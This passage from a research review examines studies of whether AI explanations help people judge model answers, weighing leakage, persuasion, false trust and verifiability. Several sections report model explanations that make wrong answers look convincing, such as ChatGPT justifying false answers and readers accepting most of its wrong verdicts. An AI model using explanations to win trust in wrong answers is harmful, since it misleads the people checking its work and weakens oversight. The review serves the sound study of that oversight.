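Leakage matters a great deal when a study measures an explanation's usefulness by whether people answer correctly after reading it. If the leaked answer is right, it helps them as much as a good reason would. But it doesn't help a rater check a model's answer, because she can already see that answer and needs a reason to believe or doubt it. An explanation can therefore score well in an answering study and be useless for oversight.

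Sun and colleagues also trained T5, a fairly small language model from Google, to write explanations in the style of each dataset. Readers compared these with the human-written ones on the same 120 questions. They thought 37.5% of T5's CoS-E-style explanations added knowledge, compared with 45.8% of the human-written ones. The gap was wider for ECQA, at about 42% compared with 63%. T5's explanations leaked the answer less often. These results are weak evidence about current models, which are far stronger than T5.

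Both rounds of ratings included the same human-written explanations, but their scores differed. Readers credited 30.0% of the CoS-E explanations with background knowledge when these appeared beside ECQA's, and 45.8% when they appeared beside T5's. The share for ECQA's explanations fell from 85.8% beside CoS-E's to about 63% beside T5's. Some of the change may come from different readers or from chance, but people seem to have judged each explanation partly against the one beside it. A high rating in such a study may only mean that the alternative was poor.

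### Better ratings without more use

Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, tested whether the explanations people rate more highly are also more useful to a machine. They trained one copy of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, only to write explanations, and a second copy to classify answers as well. BERT, the language model that answered the reading questions for Pafla and colleagues, then used these explanations to solve the ECQA and e-SNLI tasks. Three of the researchers rated the explanations for 200 items from each dataset, judging, among other things, whether each explanation gave a valid line of reasoning.

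| Explanation given to BERT | Rated valid | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **ECQA** | | |
| None | – | 33.8% |
| From the explain-only model | 28.5% | 46.0% |
| From the explain-and-classify model | 10.7% | 46.8% |
| Human-written | 49.0% | 94.5% |
| **e-SNLI** | | |
| None | – | 89.8% |
| From the explain-only model | 67.0% | 86.6% |
| From the explain-and-classify model | 68.8% | 86.3% |
| Human-written | 77.2% | 99.3% |

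On ECQA, the first model's explanations were judged to have valid reasoning nearly three times as often as the second's, yet BERT did equally well with both. Even explanations with valid reasoning in only about one case in ten raised BERT's accuracy by 13 points. On e-SNLI, about two-thirds of the model-written explanations were judged valid, but BERT did better without them. It could already solve most of those items, so explanations could help only a little, and bad ones could still lower its accuracy.

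Kunz and colleagues suspect that some nonsensical explanations helped by accident. One ECQA question asks how an archaeologist felt on seeing artifacts he knew were fake, and the option under consideration was "painful memories". The first model generated a sensible explanation, that painful memories is not a feeling. The second generated an off-topic sentence about someone who fears being embarrassed, which may have moved BERT towards a better option.

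Leakage probably explains much of BERT's success with the human-written ECQA explanations, which raised its accuracy to 94.5% even though the researchers thought only half of them were valid. In this experiment BERT classified one option at a time, and many of the dataset's explanations only state that an option is not correct. A reader would rightly call that a bad explanation, but it gives BERT the label it has to predict.

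The experiment shows that ratings can fail to predict usefulness, but not how badly they fail for human readers, because it tested the explanations on BERT. People would get little from a stray word like "embarrassed". Ratings may also mislead among people, since the more satisfied participants in the SQuAD study by Pafla and colleagues judged fewer answers correctly.

### Answering before and after

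In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured how useful model-written explanations are to people answering questions. Five crowdworkers answered each question, read a model's explanation and answered again. They did not see the model's answer unless the explanation revealed it. The explanations came from GPT-3 and two sizes of T5. The questions came from OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts. One StrategyQA question is whether Alan Greenspan has lived through at least a baker's dozen of presidents, and an explanation could help by listing them.

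The researchers recorded the majority answer before and after people read each explanation. They labeled an explanation "useful" if the majority went from wrong to right, "unsure" if it was right both times, and "not useful" if it was wrong after reading.

| Explanations by | Wrong, then right | Right both times | Wrong after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| **StrategyQA** | | | |
| GPT-3 | 20.3% | 53.9% | 25.8% |
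| T5-3B | 18.1% | 46.7% | 35.2% |
| T5-Large | 15.1% | 40.8% | 44.1% |
| **OpenBookQA** | | | |
| GPT-3 | 16.1% | 29.7% | 54.2% |
| T5-3B | 14.9% | 34.5% | 50.6% |
| T5-Large | 14.9% | 25.3% | 59.8% |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that at best only about a fifth of explanations were useful, but that share is low partly because it counts questions readers had already answered correctly. On StrategyQA, readers answered at least 53.9% of the questions correctly before they saw GPT-3's explanations, so at most 46.1% of the explanations could correct a reader's answer. Of all the explanations, 20.3% did so, which is at least 44% of those that could. The same calculation gives at least 25% for T5-Large.

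The last column is harder to interpret, because it combines readers who stayed wrong with readers who had been right until the explanation misled them. The paper describes these explanations as misleading, but the categories don't separate an explanation that did nothing from one that did harm. As a result, they can't even show whether readers gained overall:

change in accuracy = share corrected − share misled

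For GPT-3 on StrategyQA, the share misled could be from 0% to 25.8%, so the change in accuracy is between a gain of 20.3 points and a loss of 5.5 points. For T5-Large, it is between a gain of 15.1 points and a loss of 29.0 points.

The instructions may also have made readers more willing to follow the explanations. One worked example asks whether surgery can prevent an existential crisis. The imagined reader answers no, then reads that surgery can help people find meaning in their lives and changes the answer to yes. Participants who learned from this example would accept an explanation even when their own first answer was more sensible. That is reasonable for testing what information an explanation contains, but it makes the study a poor guide to how readily people reject bad explanations.

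A flawed explanation can still lead readers to the correct answer. One explanation that counted as useful addressed whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. It dated the movement to the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early, and gave Capone's birth year as 1888. Readers switched to yes, which is correct. On a yes-or-no question, anyone who switches from a wrong answer ends up with the right one, whatever their reason for switching.

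Joshi and colleagues tested whether readers had learned anything from the explanations by asking them follow-up questions on StrategyQA topics. One original question asks whether the Moscow Kremlin would fit inside Disneyland, and the explanation gives their areas as 68 and 85 acres. The follow-up asks whether the Kremlin is bigger, which changes the answer from yes to no. A reader who had taken in the areas would get this right, but one who had only picked up a leaked "yes" would get it wrong. Explanations that had been useful for the original question also raised accuracy on the follow-ups, while explanations that had not been useful often lowered it. This is the study's best evidence that some explanations misled people, because it compares their accuracy before and after they saw an explanation. The dataset's human-written explanations helped most, but their writers had the correct answers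 and the models did not.

The more accurate model did not write more useful explanations. T5-Large answered 67% of the StrategyQA questions correctly and GPT-3 only 60%, but readers were right 74% of the time after GPT-3's explanations and 56% after T5-Large's. Readers of GPT-3's explanations did better than GPT-3 itself, but readers of T5-Large's would have done better if they had been given only its answers and copied them. On individual questions, too, whether the model was right was almost unrelated to whether its explanation helped. The researchers tried to improve T5-Large by rewarding it for explanations that helped another model with follow-up questions. The share of explanations after which readers answered incorrectly fell from 44.1% to 40.2%, a difference of about 18 of the 458 test questions, which could be chance.

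### Reasoning with the answer removed

Current models write much better explanations than GPT-3 or T5, and a recent study found a clear benefit from them. In *LLM4Trust*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had language models estimate how much one member of an online community trusts another, given a network of who trusts whom. They gave 12 of these problems to 20 volunteers who knew some basic mathematics but had never done such a task. Each volunteer saw every problem twice, once without an explanation and once with step-by-step reasoning by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers removed the model's final answer so that people would read the reasoning carefully.

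With the reasoning, accuracy rose by 28.97% and confidence, on a scale from 1 to 4, by 24.73%. The accuracy figure is probably a relative increase. Twenty people answering 12 problems make 240 answers per condition, so if every answer counted equally, a gap in percentage points would have to be a multiple of 1/240, and 28.97 isn't. Only two pairs of scores would then produce the published figure:

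138 correct answers against 107, or 57.5% against 44.6%

187 correct answers against 145, or 77.9% against 60.4%

A gain of either 13 or 17.5 points is probably too large to be chance, but showing each person the same problem twice makes the cause harder to identify. If the version with reasoning came second, volunteers may have done better partly because they had already thought about the problem. If it came first, they may have remembered the reasoning when they saw the problem without it, which would make the gain look smaller than it was. The reasoning could also have taught them how the task works, for example that trust passed along a chain of people is only as strong as its weakest link. That would help a beginner much more than someone who already knows the rules.

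Removing the final answer reduces leakage but can't rule it out, because the last steps of an argument often make its conclusion obvious. Volunteers who worked out the model's answer could have adopted it. In the paper's main tests, the three models were right about 67% of the time on problems from the same network, so volunteers who copied them would also have copied their mistakes. Volunteers may have become more confident even on the problems the models got wrong, but an average over all 12 problems can't show whether they did.

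## Judging answers with only the model's explanation to go on

Someone who can't solve a problem and has nowhere to look up the answer can judge a model's answer only by the model's explanation. She may notice a contradiction, a step that doesn't follow or a hesitant tone. These signs help her only if they are more common in explanations of wrong answers than of right ones.

### Exam problems beyond the rater's reach

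Palod and colleagues created this situation with their entrance-exam problems, where half of the answers each person judged were wrong. One of the five groups saw only DeepSeek R1's answers. A second group also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of that trace, which GPT-4o-mini wrote in under 250 words. DeepSeek V3 wrote the explanations for the other two groups. For the one-sided version, the researchers told V3 to explain within 250 words why the answer was correct. For the two-sided version, V3 wrote up to 250 words on why the answer might be correct and up to 250 on why it might not be.

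One problem was to evaluate an integral, and R1 got it right. The trace works through the calculation with interruptions such as "But wait: Is that property always valid?" In the two-sided version, the case against the answer lists mistakes that somebody could make, such as getting a sign wrong while integrating by parts, but identifies no actual mistake. A reader who followed the calculation could tell that these objections were hypothetical, but anyone else would see two arguments of similar length.

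The table gives the published results, with d′ calculated from the two acceptance rates.

| What raters saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | d′ | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 0.16 | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 0.44 | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 0.57 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 0.39 | 43.6% |
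| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 | 40.9% |

The accuracies don't follow exactly from the acceptance rates, probably because they rest on slightly fewer verdicts in some groups.

### Did the explanations only persuade?

Palod and colleagues found that one-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points but of wrong answers by only 4. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and didn't change acceptance of wrong answers. These figures don't fit well with their conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided text helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

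People who saw traces accepted 64.5% of all answers, compared with 57.3% for people who saw the answer alone. They accepted 75% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones. If traces had only made them more lenient, those figures would have been about 67% and 62%. Traces and two-sided explanations led to the same accuracy and almost the same d′, but people were more lenient with traces, which matters if accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one.

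Palod and colleagues also write that only the two-sided group accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer-only group, but the group that read summaries did too. Every kind of explanation also lowered false trust, the measure in the paper's title, compared with the answer alone. The researchers acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that people with limited knowledge couldn't tell right from wrong when they saw only an answer. But if that is why false trust was lower in the other groups, the explanations must have given people some help in judging the answers.

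The main text of the paper reports no significance tests, and few of the differences would pass one. The widest gap in false acceptance is the 11 points between one-sided and two-sided explanations, and a simple test on the counts gives p = 0.12. People accepted more right answers with traces (p = 0.03) and with one-sided explanations (p = 0.04) than with the answer alone. These are the only two differences from the answer alone that fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, and neither would survive a correction for the eight comparisons. The widest gap in d′, between traces and the answer alone, has a p-value of about 0.11. The real uncertainty is larger than these p-values suggest, because each person gave eight verdicts. On these totals, the experiment can't show that two-sided explanations work better than traces, or that either works better than the answer alone.

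### What people knew beforehand

The next table shows the share of correct verdicts, grouped by what participants had said beforehand about whether they could solve the problem. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| What raters saw | Knew it | Might solve it | Could not solve it | Last two combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% (28 of 35) | 47.4% (46 of 97) | 46.7% (28 of 60) | 47.1% |
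| One-sided explanation | 76.9% (10 of 13) | 61.0% (64 of 105) | 51.2% (42 of 82) | 56.7% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% (7 of 11) | 61.7% (58 of 94) | 58.9% (56 of 95) | 60.3% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% (19 of 24) | 51.8% (43 of 83) | 57.0% (53 of 93) | 54.5% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% (8 of 13) | 64.0% (57 of 89) | 56.7% (51 of 90) | 60.3% |

The answer-only group claimed to know the solution for 35 of 192 problems, while the trace group did so for 11 of 200. The explanations can't have caused this difference, because nobody had seen one yet. Probably a few well-prepared people ended up in the answer-only group by chance, and their verdicts raised its average.

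The last column leaves those verdicts out, so it is closer to what Palod and colleagues wanted to test. People who saw only the answer did no better than chance on these problems, while people with traces or two-sided explanations were right 60.3% of the time. Each gap has a p-value of about 0.01, which would narrowly miss the significance threshold after a correction for four comparisons. Traces again mainly affected how people judged right answers, raising acceptance from 52% to 74%, while acceptance of wrong answers went from 58% to 53%. These results are better evidence than the totals that the explanations informed people. However, the comparison was made after the fact, and some of the gap may exist only because the answer-only group fell below 50% by chance.

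Palod and colleagues say two-sided explanations help most when people aren't confident that they can solve a problem. That holds for people who thought they might solve it with more time. Among those who said they couldn't, traces had slightly higher accuracy and slightly lower false trust (43.9% against 45.9%) than two-sided explanations, but these gaps are far too small to rank the two. Summaries did ten points worse than full traces among people who thought they might solve the problem. This may be because a summary drops steps that a half-competent reader could check, but chance could also produce a gap of that size.

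### Feeling helped

After each verdict, participants who had seen an explanation said whether it helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes most often for V3's after-the-fact, one-sided explanations and least often for R1's actual traces. The false acceptance rate for each reply can also be calculated from the published percentages.

| What raters saw | Share rated helpful | False acceptance when helpful | False acceptance when not |
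|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided explanation | 83.0% | 60% (49 of 82) | 50% (9 of 18) |
| Reasoning trace | 56.5% | 84% (43 of 51) | 22% (11 of 49) |
| Summary of the trace | 64.0% | 71% (44 of 62) | 18% (7 of 38) |
| Two-sided explanation | 72.4% | 45% (30 of 66) | 50% (15 of 30) |

People accepted 84% of the wrong answers when they felt the trace had helped them, and 22% when they didn't. Feeling helped was a poor guide to whether an answer was right, because people called 62 of 100 traces for right answers helpful and 51 of 100 traces for wrong answers helpful.

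Palod and colleagues take this to mean that people who find a trace helpful come to believe its conclusion. But people judged the answer before they rated the trace, so the judgment could also have affected the rating. Someone who had just rejected an answer may have been reluctant to call the reasoning behind it helpful. Two-sided text includes reasons to reject the answer, so a person could reject it and still call the text helpful. This may be why helpfulness and false acceptance were nearly unrelated in the group that read two-sided text.

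### Facts that most people get wrong

Kim and colleagues' experiment with 308 people gives much stronger evidence that explanations can persuade people without informing them. They took 12 two-option questions from children's books of surprising facts, choosing ones that fewer than half of 50 pilot participants had answered correctly. One question was whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young (no, because echidnas also lay eggs). Each person answered eight questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was right on four.

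For each question, the researchers asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer was correct and, in a separate explanation, why the wrong answer was correct. Participants received a flat fee and agreed not to search the web, but they could open the three links that came with half of Theta's replies. Each question had only two possible answers, so giving the same answer as Theta amounted to accepting its answer.

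| What raters saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When shown only the answer, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the questions were chosen to be ones that most people's intuitions get wrong. With sourced and unsourced replies combined, explanations raised acceptance of right answers from 70.3% to 79.1% and of wrong answers from 73.2% to 79.9%. These increases are nearly equal, so d′, which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones, hardly changed, going from −0.09 to −0.03. Each acceptance rate is based on 616 verdicts, about six times as many as the corresponding rates for the exam problems.

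Explanations seemed to inform people in one experiment but not in the other, perhaps because the types of question differed. A high-school graduate can follow some of the steps in a physics solution and may notice when one fails. An explanation of a surprising fact mostly adds more facts, which a reader who doesn't know the answer probably doesn't know either. How the explanations were produced may matter too. R1 generated its traces while trying to solve the problems, so a trace that led to a wrong answer may have contained visible signs of difficulty. ChatGPT started from the answer and only had to make it sound right.

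Three of the 12 explanations ChatGPT wrote for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One supported the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put only about half of them there. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one (p = 0.002). Without an explanation, they accepted 73.2%. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, so the difference may also reflect how tempting the wrong answers to those three questions were. Even so, people usually accepted the answers with contradictory explanations, although some arithmetic would have been enough to notice the contradictions.

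Sources were the only addition that led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and they did so with or without an explanation. People opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. Those who opened links took about twice as long and rejected 37.0% of the wrong answers, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so part of this difference may be due to more careful readers opening links. Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, which undid most of the reduction from the sources.

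### Confidence and length

Explanations also made people more confident in their own answers, even when Theta's answer was wrong. Kim and colleagues found that, for answers without sources, explanations raised average confidence on a seven-point scale from 4.55 to 5.26 when Theta was right and from 4.92 to 5.47 when it was wrong. People rated the justifications for right and wrong answers almost identically, at 5.52 and 5.51. They wanted to ask a follow-up question about two-thirds of the time when Theta gave only an answer, but only 28% of the time when it added an explanation. The drop was just as steep for wrong answers, where another question might have exposed the mistake.

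Longer text further increases people's confidence in a model's answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people each estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct for 40 questions. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The models were right on 50% to 63% of the questions in the pool.

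The researchers measured discrimination by AUC, the probability that a person gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and scored between 0.59 and 0.60. Under the assumptions behind d′, an AUC of 0.59 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.32, in the same range as the results for the exam problems. The probabilities the models assigned to their own answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so they contained information about which answers were doubtful, and little of it came through in the explanations. In a statement from UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers calls this shortfall the "discrimination gap". He uses "calibration gap" for the mismatch between how sure a model is and how sure people think it is.

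That experiment had no answer-only group, but the second one came close to having one. In it, 179 people saw answers in nine styles, which combined three levels of stated confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) with a long explanation, a short one or none. Depending on the model, the long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34. Answers with no explanation had about nine words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

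People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones. The data were 25 times as likely if length affected confidence as if it didn't (a Bayes factor of 25). People were also more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none (a Bayes factor above 100). Longer explanations did not help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data were about four times as likely if there was no difference between them. Both AUCs are low partly because Steyvers and colleagues varied the stated certainty without regard to how sure the model was, so it misled people as often as it helped.

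People responded strongly to that wording, so Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed only the cases in which the stated certainty matched the model's internal probability. In these cases, people distinguished right answers from wrong ones clearly better than with the ordinary explanations for two of the models, and moderately better for PaLM2. The researchers selected these cases from responses they already had, so nobody in the experiment used a system whose stated certainty always matched its internal probability.

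On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an answer of their own, and the matched wording did not make those choices more accurate. A person can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing which of the others is right. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, and the model was right in 39%.

### Visual puzzles

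In a study that preceded their LSAT experiment, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that confidence and accuracy can also diverge within a single decision (*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*). They used RAVEN matrices, puzzles in which a person works out the rule behind a grid of shapes and picks the missing panel from eight options. Everything needed to check an answer is on the screen, but most people in these studies couldn't find the answer by themselves.

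In the first study, 27 master's students answered puzzles and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI's answer, followed by an explanation, and could change their own answer after each. For some puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the answer and a few lines of reasoning. For others, a specialised network called DCNet gave the answer, and a heat map showed which parts of the image had influenced it.

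| Stage | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy by 13 points (p < 0.001) and left confidence about the same. Seeing the explanation raised confidence (p = 0.010) but not accuracy (p = 0.96). Everyone went through the three stages in the same order, so some of that rise in confidence may come from having had longer to think.

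An average could hide people correcting some errors while accepting others, so the researchers looked separately at 206 cases in which a student's first answer differed from the AI's. When the AI was wrong, students were correct in 33 of 98 cases both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, they were correct in 70 of 108 cases before and 67 after. The explanations barely changed the results in either case, although with so few people the study could have missed a moderate effect. Students' confidence in their first answer mattered more. They adopted the AI's answer in 82% of cases when their initial confidence was 1, but in only 36% when it was 5.

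The second study split 100 people into five groups of 20 and gave each person ten hard puzzles. People without help solved 24.6% of them. The other four groups saw an AI's answer, which was right six times in ten. They scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences between them. People who also read Claude's explanations agreed with 84.2% of its right answers but recovered from only 16.2% of its errors, the lowest rate of any format. Those who saw DCNet's probabilities for the eight options agreed with 75.8% of its right answers and recovered from 37.5% of its errors.

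These recovery rates look very different, but the overall test across the four formats falls just short of significance (p = 0.055). As in the LSAT study, some people may also have rejected a wrong answer without finding the right one. Cohen and colleagues also used different models and puzzles for different formats, which weakens the comparison. Claude made the four errors in the explanation group and DCNet made those in the probability group, and Claude's may have been harder to correct.

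## Judging answers with the evidence at hand

Raters who have a passage, a document or search results in front of them can check an answer without any explanation, so an explanation can usually only save them effort. In *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), Fok and Weld argue more generally that an explanation improves a person's decision only if it helps her verify the model's answer with less effort than doing the task herself. They think it hardly matters for a single decision whether the explanation is faithful.

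### When checking is cheaper than solving

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. A model's answer is that a path leads from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the model or solve the maze. If the model draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, which takes far less time than searching for a path. Fok and Weld compare this to a well-known class of computer science problems whose solutions can take exponentially long to find but are quick to check.

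Suppose the explanation lets her recognise every right answer, and she solves the problem herself whenever the model is wrong. If the model is right with probability a and she is right with probability h when she works alone, then

accuracy together = a + (1 − a) × h

Fok and Weld imagine a model that names the object in a picture and is right only 10% of the time. Someone who gets 80% right alone would reach 82% with its help, and someone who gets 50% right would reach 55%. Both do better than they or the model would alone, which researchers call complementary performance. So even a poor model can raise accuracy if its answers are easy to check, but it may not save any time. If checking takes time c and solving takes time s, then

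average time together = c + (1 − a) × s

Checking a model's answer before solving the problem oneself saves time on average only when c is less than a × s, where c is the time to check, s is the time to solve, and a is the fraction of the model's answers that are right. Checking must therefore take less than 10% as long as solving if the model is right 10% of the time, but can take just under 90% as long if the model is right 90% of the time.

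Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the maze case with a simulated AI. They varied how much people stood to gain and how much effort the task took, and found that explanations did reduce over-reliance in some situations. In their account, people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the effort and risk of relying on the AI. If so, over-reliance is partly a choice, and making answers easier to check can reduce it.

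A path drawn through a maze can show that there is a way out, but a path that runs through a wall doesn't show that there is none, since there may be another route. If the question were which of three exits is nearest, a path to one of them would help very little. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to all three. An argument for one option on a multiple-choice question has the same weakness. In the study by Cohen and colleagues, GPT-5 commented on all four LSAT options, which is more like showing the path to every exit.

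Highlighted words in a film review don't let a reader check whether the model labeled it correctly. Fok and Weld describe a review that praises the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. If a model labels the review positive and highlights the praise, the reader can see why, but she has to read the rest to find out that the label is wrong. In the review task by Bansal and colleagues, such highlights helped people no more than the model's confidence score did. But if the question is where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence giving his birthplace as Ulm is enough to check the answer, as long as the reader trusts the source.

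Fok and Weld also list 29 earlier comparisons and mark whether the explanations allowed verification. In the five where they did, people with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. In 21 of the other 24, people with the AI did not outperform both, and in the remaining three they did so even without explanations. All 29 comparisons fit the theory, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were published, so the table is a weak test of it. They classified Bansal and colleagues' LSAT explanations as not allowing verification, yet GPT-5's explanations for the same kind of question later raised accuracy by 24 points. Either GPT-5's explanations allowed verification in a way the earlier ones didn't, or explanations can also help in some other way.

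The meta-analysis that Pafla and colleagues cite combined the sizes of the effects, which the table doesn't do, and some of the effects it found were tiny. Tiny effects are consistent with the theory, because most of the explanations in this literature are highlights or lists of influential factors, but they would also be consistent with explanations being of little use to anyone.

### Pointing to the right sentence

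Before chatbots, researchers mostly tested explanations that pointed to part of a passage. *QED* (Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) proposed a format with three steps. The explanation picks out the sentence that contains the answer, matches the things named in the question to the things named in that sentence, and shows that the rest of the sentence implies what the question asks. For example, one question is who wrote the film Howl's Moving Castle. The passage says that Hayao Miyazaki wrote and directed the film, and that Diana Wynne Jones wrote the novel it is based on. Matching "the film" in the question to the film in the sentence shows why the answer is Miyazaki rather than Jones.

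The researchers tested the format by asking 354 people to judge answers to questions that users had typed into Google. Everyone saw the passage with the answer highlighted. Some also saw the sentence highlighted, and others saw the matched phrases as well. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand to imitate a model that reasons in this way. They told everyone, truthfully, that the system was wrong about half the time, but people still accepted about 71% of its answers. The false acceptance rates below are calculated from the published accuracies.

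| What raters saw besides the passage | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 90.4% | 55.4% | 67.5% |
| Answer and sentence | 92.4% | 52.9% | 69.7% |
| Answer and QED explanation | 90.6% | 50.3% | 70.2% |

QED explanations reduced false acceptance by about five points (p = 0.015). Highlighting the sentence reduced it by half as much, which could be chance (p = 0.08). However, people given only the highlighting accepted slightly more right answers, so their d′, which measures how well they told right answers from wrong ones, was 1.36, compared with 1.31 for those given the full explanation and 1.17 for those given neither. The matched phrases therefore seem to have done little except make people more reluctant to accept answers.

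The false acceptance rates are high for people who had the evidence in front of them, partly because of how the questions were chosen. The wrong answers were ones the model had proposed with confidence, and the right ones were answers it had failed to give, so the model's mistakes were probably tempting. The raters also had no training. Still, a person who has the passage may well not read it closely enough to catch a plausible error.

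A sentence taken out of its passage can be hard to follow. In *Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers*, Eisenstein, Andor and colleagues (2022) give the example of a question about who revived Eshmun, a young man in a myth, where the key sentence calls her only "the grieving goddess". They trained a model to insert the missing name in brackets, so that the sentence reads "The grieving goddess [Astarte] revived Eshmun". The model then had to answer from the selected text alone. This makes the explanation faithful in one respect, because the reader sees all the text the model had in the last step. But the share of exactly correct answers on these questions fell from 80.4% for a model that read the whole passage to 68.2%, and to 51.9% without the bracketed names.

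For the human test, Eisenstein and colleagues took 470 questions on which all three versions of the model gave the same answer. That answer was wrong for half the questions. Raters saw the passage alone, the passage with the selected text highlighted, or the passage with both highlighting and bracketed names. Each question received 18 ratings in each condition. The researchers report that the selected text helped raters judge answers quickly and accurately. In ordinary use, however, raters would not often meet wrong answers on which the versions agree. The model that read the whole passage was exactly right 88% of the time when the version with bracketed names agreed with it, and 58% when it did not.

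Both experiments gave the passage to everyone, so they measured only the value of pointing to the right part of it. *Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) measured the value of the evidence itself. Its model searched Wikipedia for the answers, and some participants received none of the Wikipedia text. Seven groups of 75 people took part, and each person judged 40 answers, half of them wrong. Accepting a right answer earned 15 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 15 cents, and rejecting an answer earned nothing. Someone who accepted everything could therefore expect no bonus, so participants had a stronger reason to check than in most of these studies. Because many people put such questions to voice assistants, five of the groups heard the answers instead of reading them.

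| What people received | Accuracy when heard | Accuracy when read |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.2% | – |
| Answer and the model's confidence | 68.1% | – |
| Confidence and one sentence of evidence | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Confidence and a paragraph of evidence | 70.4% | 77.6% |
| Confidence and a one-sentence summary | 71.3% | – |

Hearing a sentence of evidence raised people's accuracy in judging answers by 7.5 points over the confidence score alone (p < 0.01), although the score already helped a lot. A paragraph of evidence was significantly more useful on a screen than read aloud, probably because readers can go back over it. The researchers also wrote one-sentence summaries that packed in extra facts from the paragraph. Listeners did significantly worse with these than with a plain sentence from Wikipedia.

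González and colleagues found that explanations helped people judge answers better than a confidence score adjusted to match the model's real accuracy. Few earlier experiments had found this advantage. But the study excluded questions where the model was right but its evidence didn't show that the answer was right. With a real system, such cases would lead people to reject some right answers. The study also had no group that read answers without evidence, so the results for reading have no baseline of their own.

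### Passages or a chatbot's explanation

A chatbot can read the passages and report what they say, which saves time, but the reader then depends on the model's account of the evidence. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared this with reading the passages directly. It used claims that people had written from Wikipedia to fool others, such as one stating, correctly, that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Eighty crowdworkers, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims, half of them true.

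One group saw only the claims. A second also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs retrieved by a search system, averaging 188 words each. A third saw a short explanation that ChatGPT generated from the same paragraphs, including a verdict on whether the claim was true. A fourth saw two ChatGPT explanations, one for the claim and one against it. The fifth saw the paragraphs and the third group's explanation, with citations linking the two.

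People were right 59% of the time with the claim alone, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with ChatGPT's explanation. Reading the paragraphs took 2.53 minutes per claim, against 1.01 minutes for the explanation. The explanation's advantage is less clear when the claims are divided by whether ChatGPT was right about them.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Average of the two |
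|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 66.5% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 61% |
| Arguments on both sides | 73% | 56% | 64.5% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% | 65% |

When ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, people who read it were right only 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They accepted the other 65% of its wrong verdicts. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, which suggests that nothing in the text led them to look harder. The explanation saved time, but it did not help readers verify the verdict, as Fok and Weld's theory requires, because it described evidence they couldn't see. A path drawn through a maze is easy to check because the walls are on the page.

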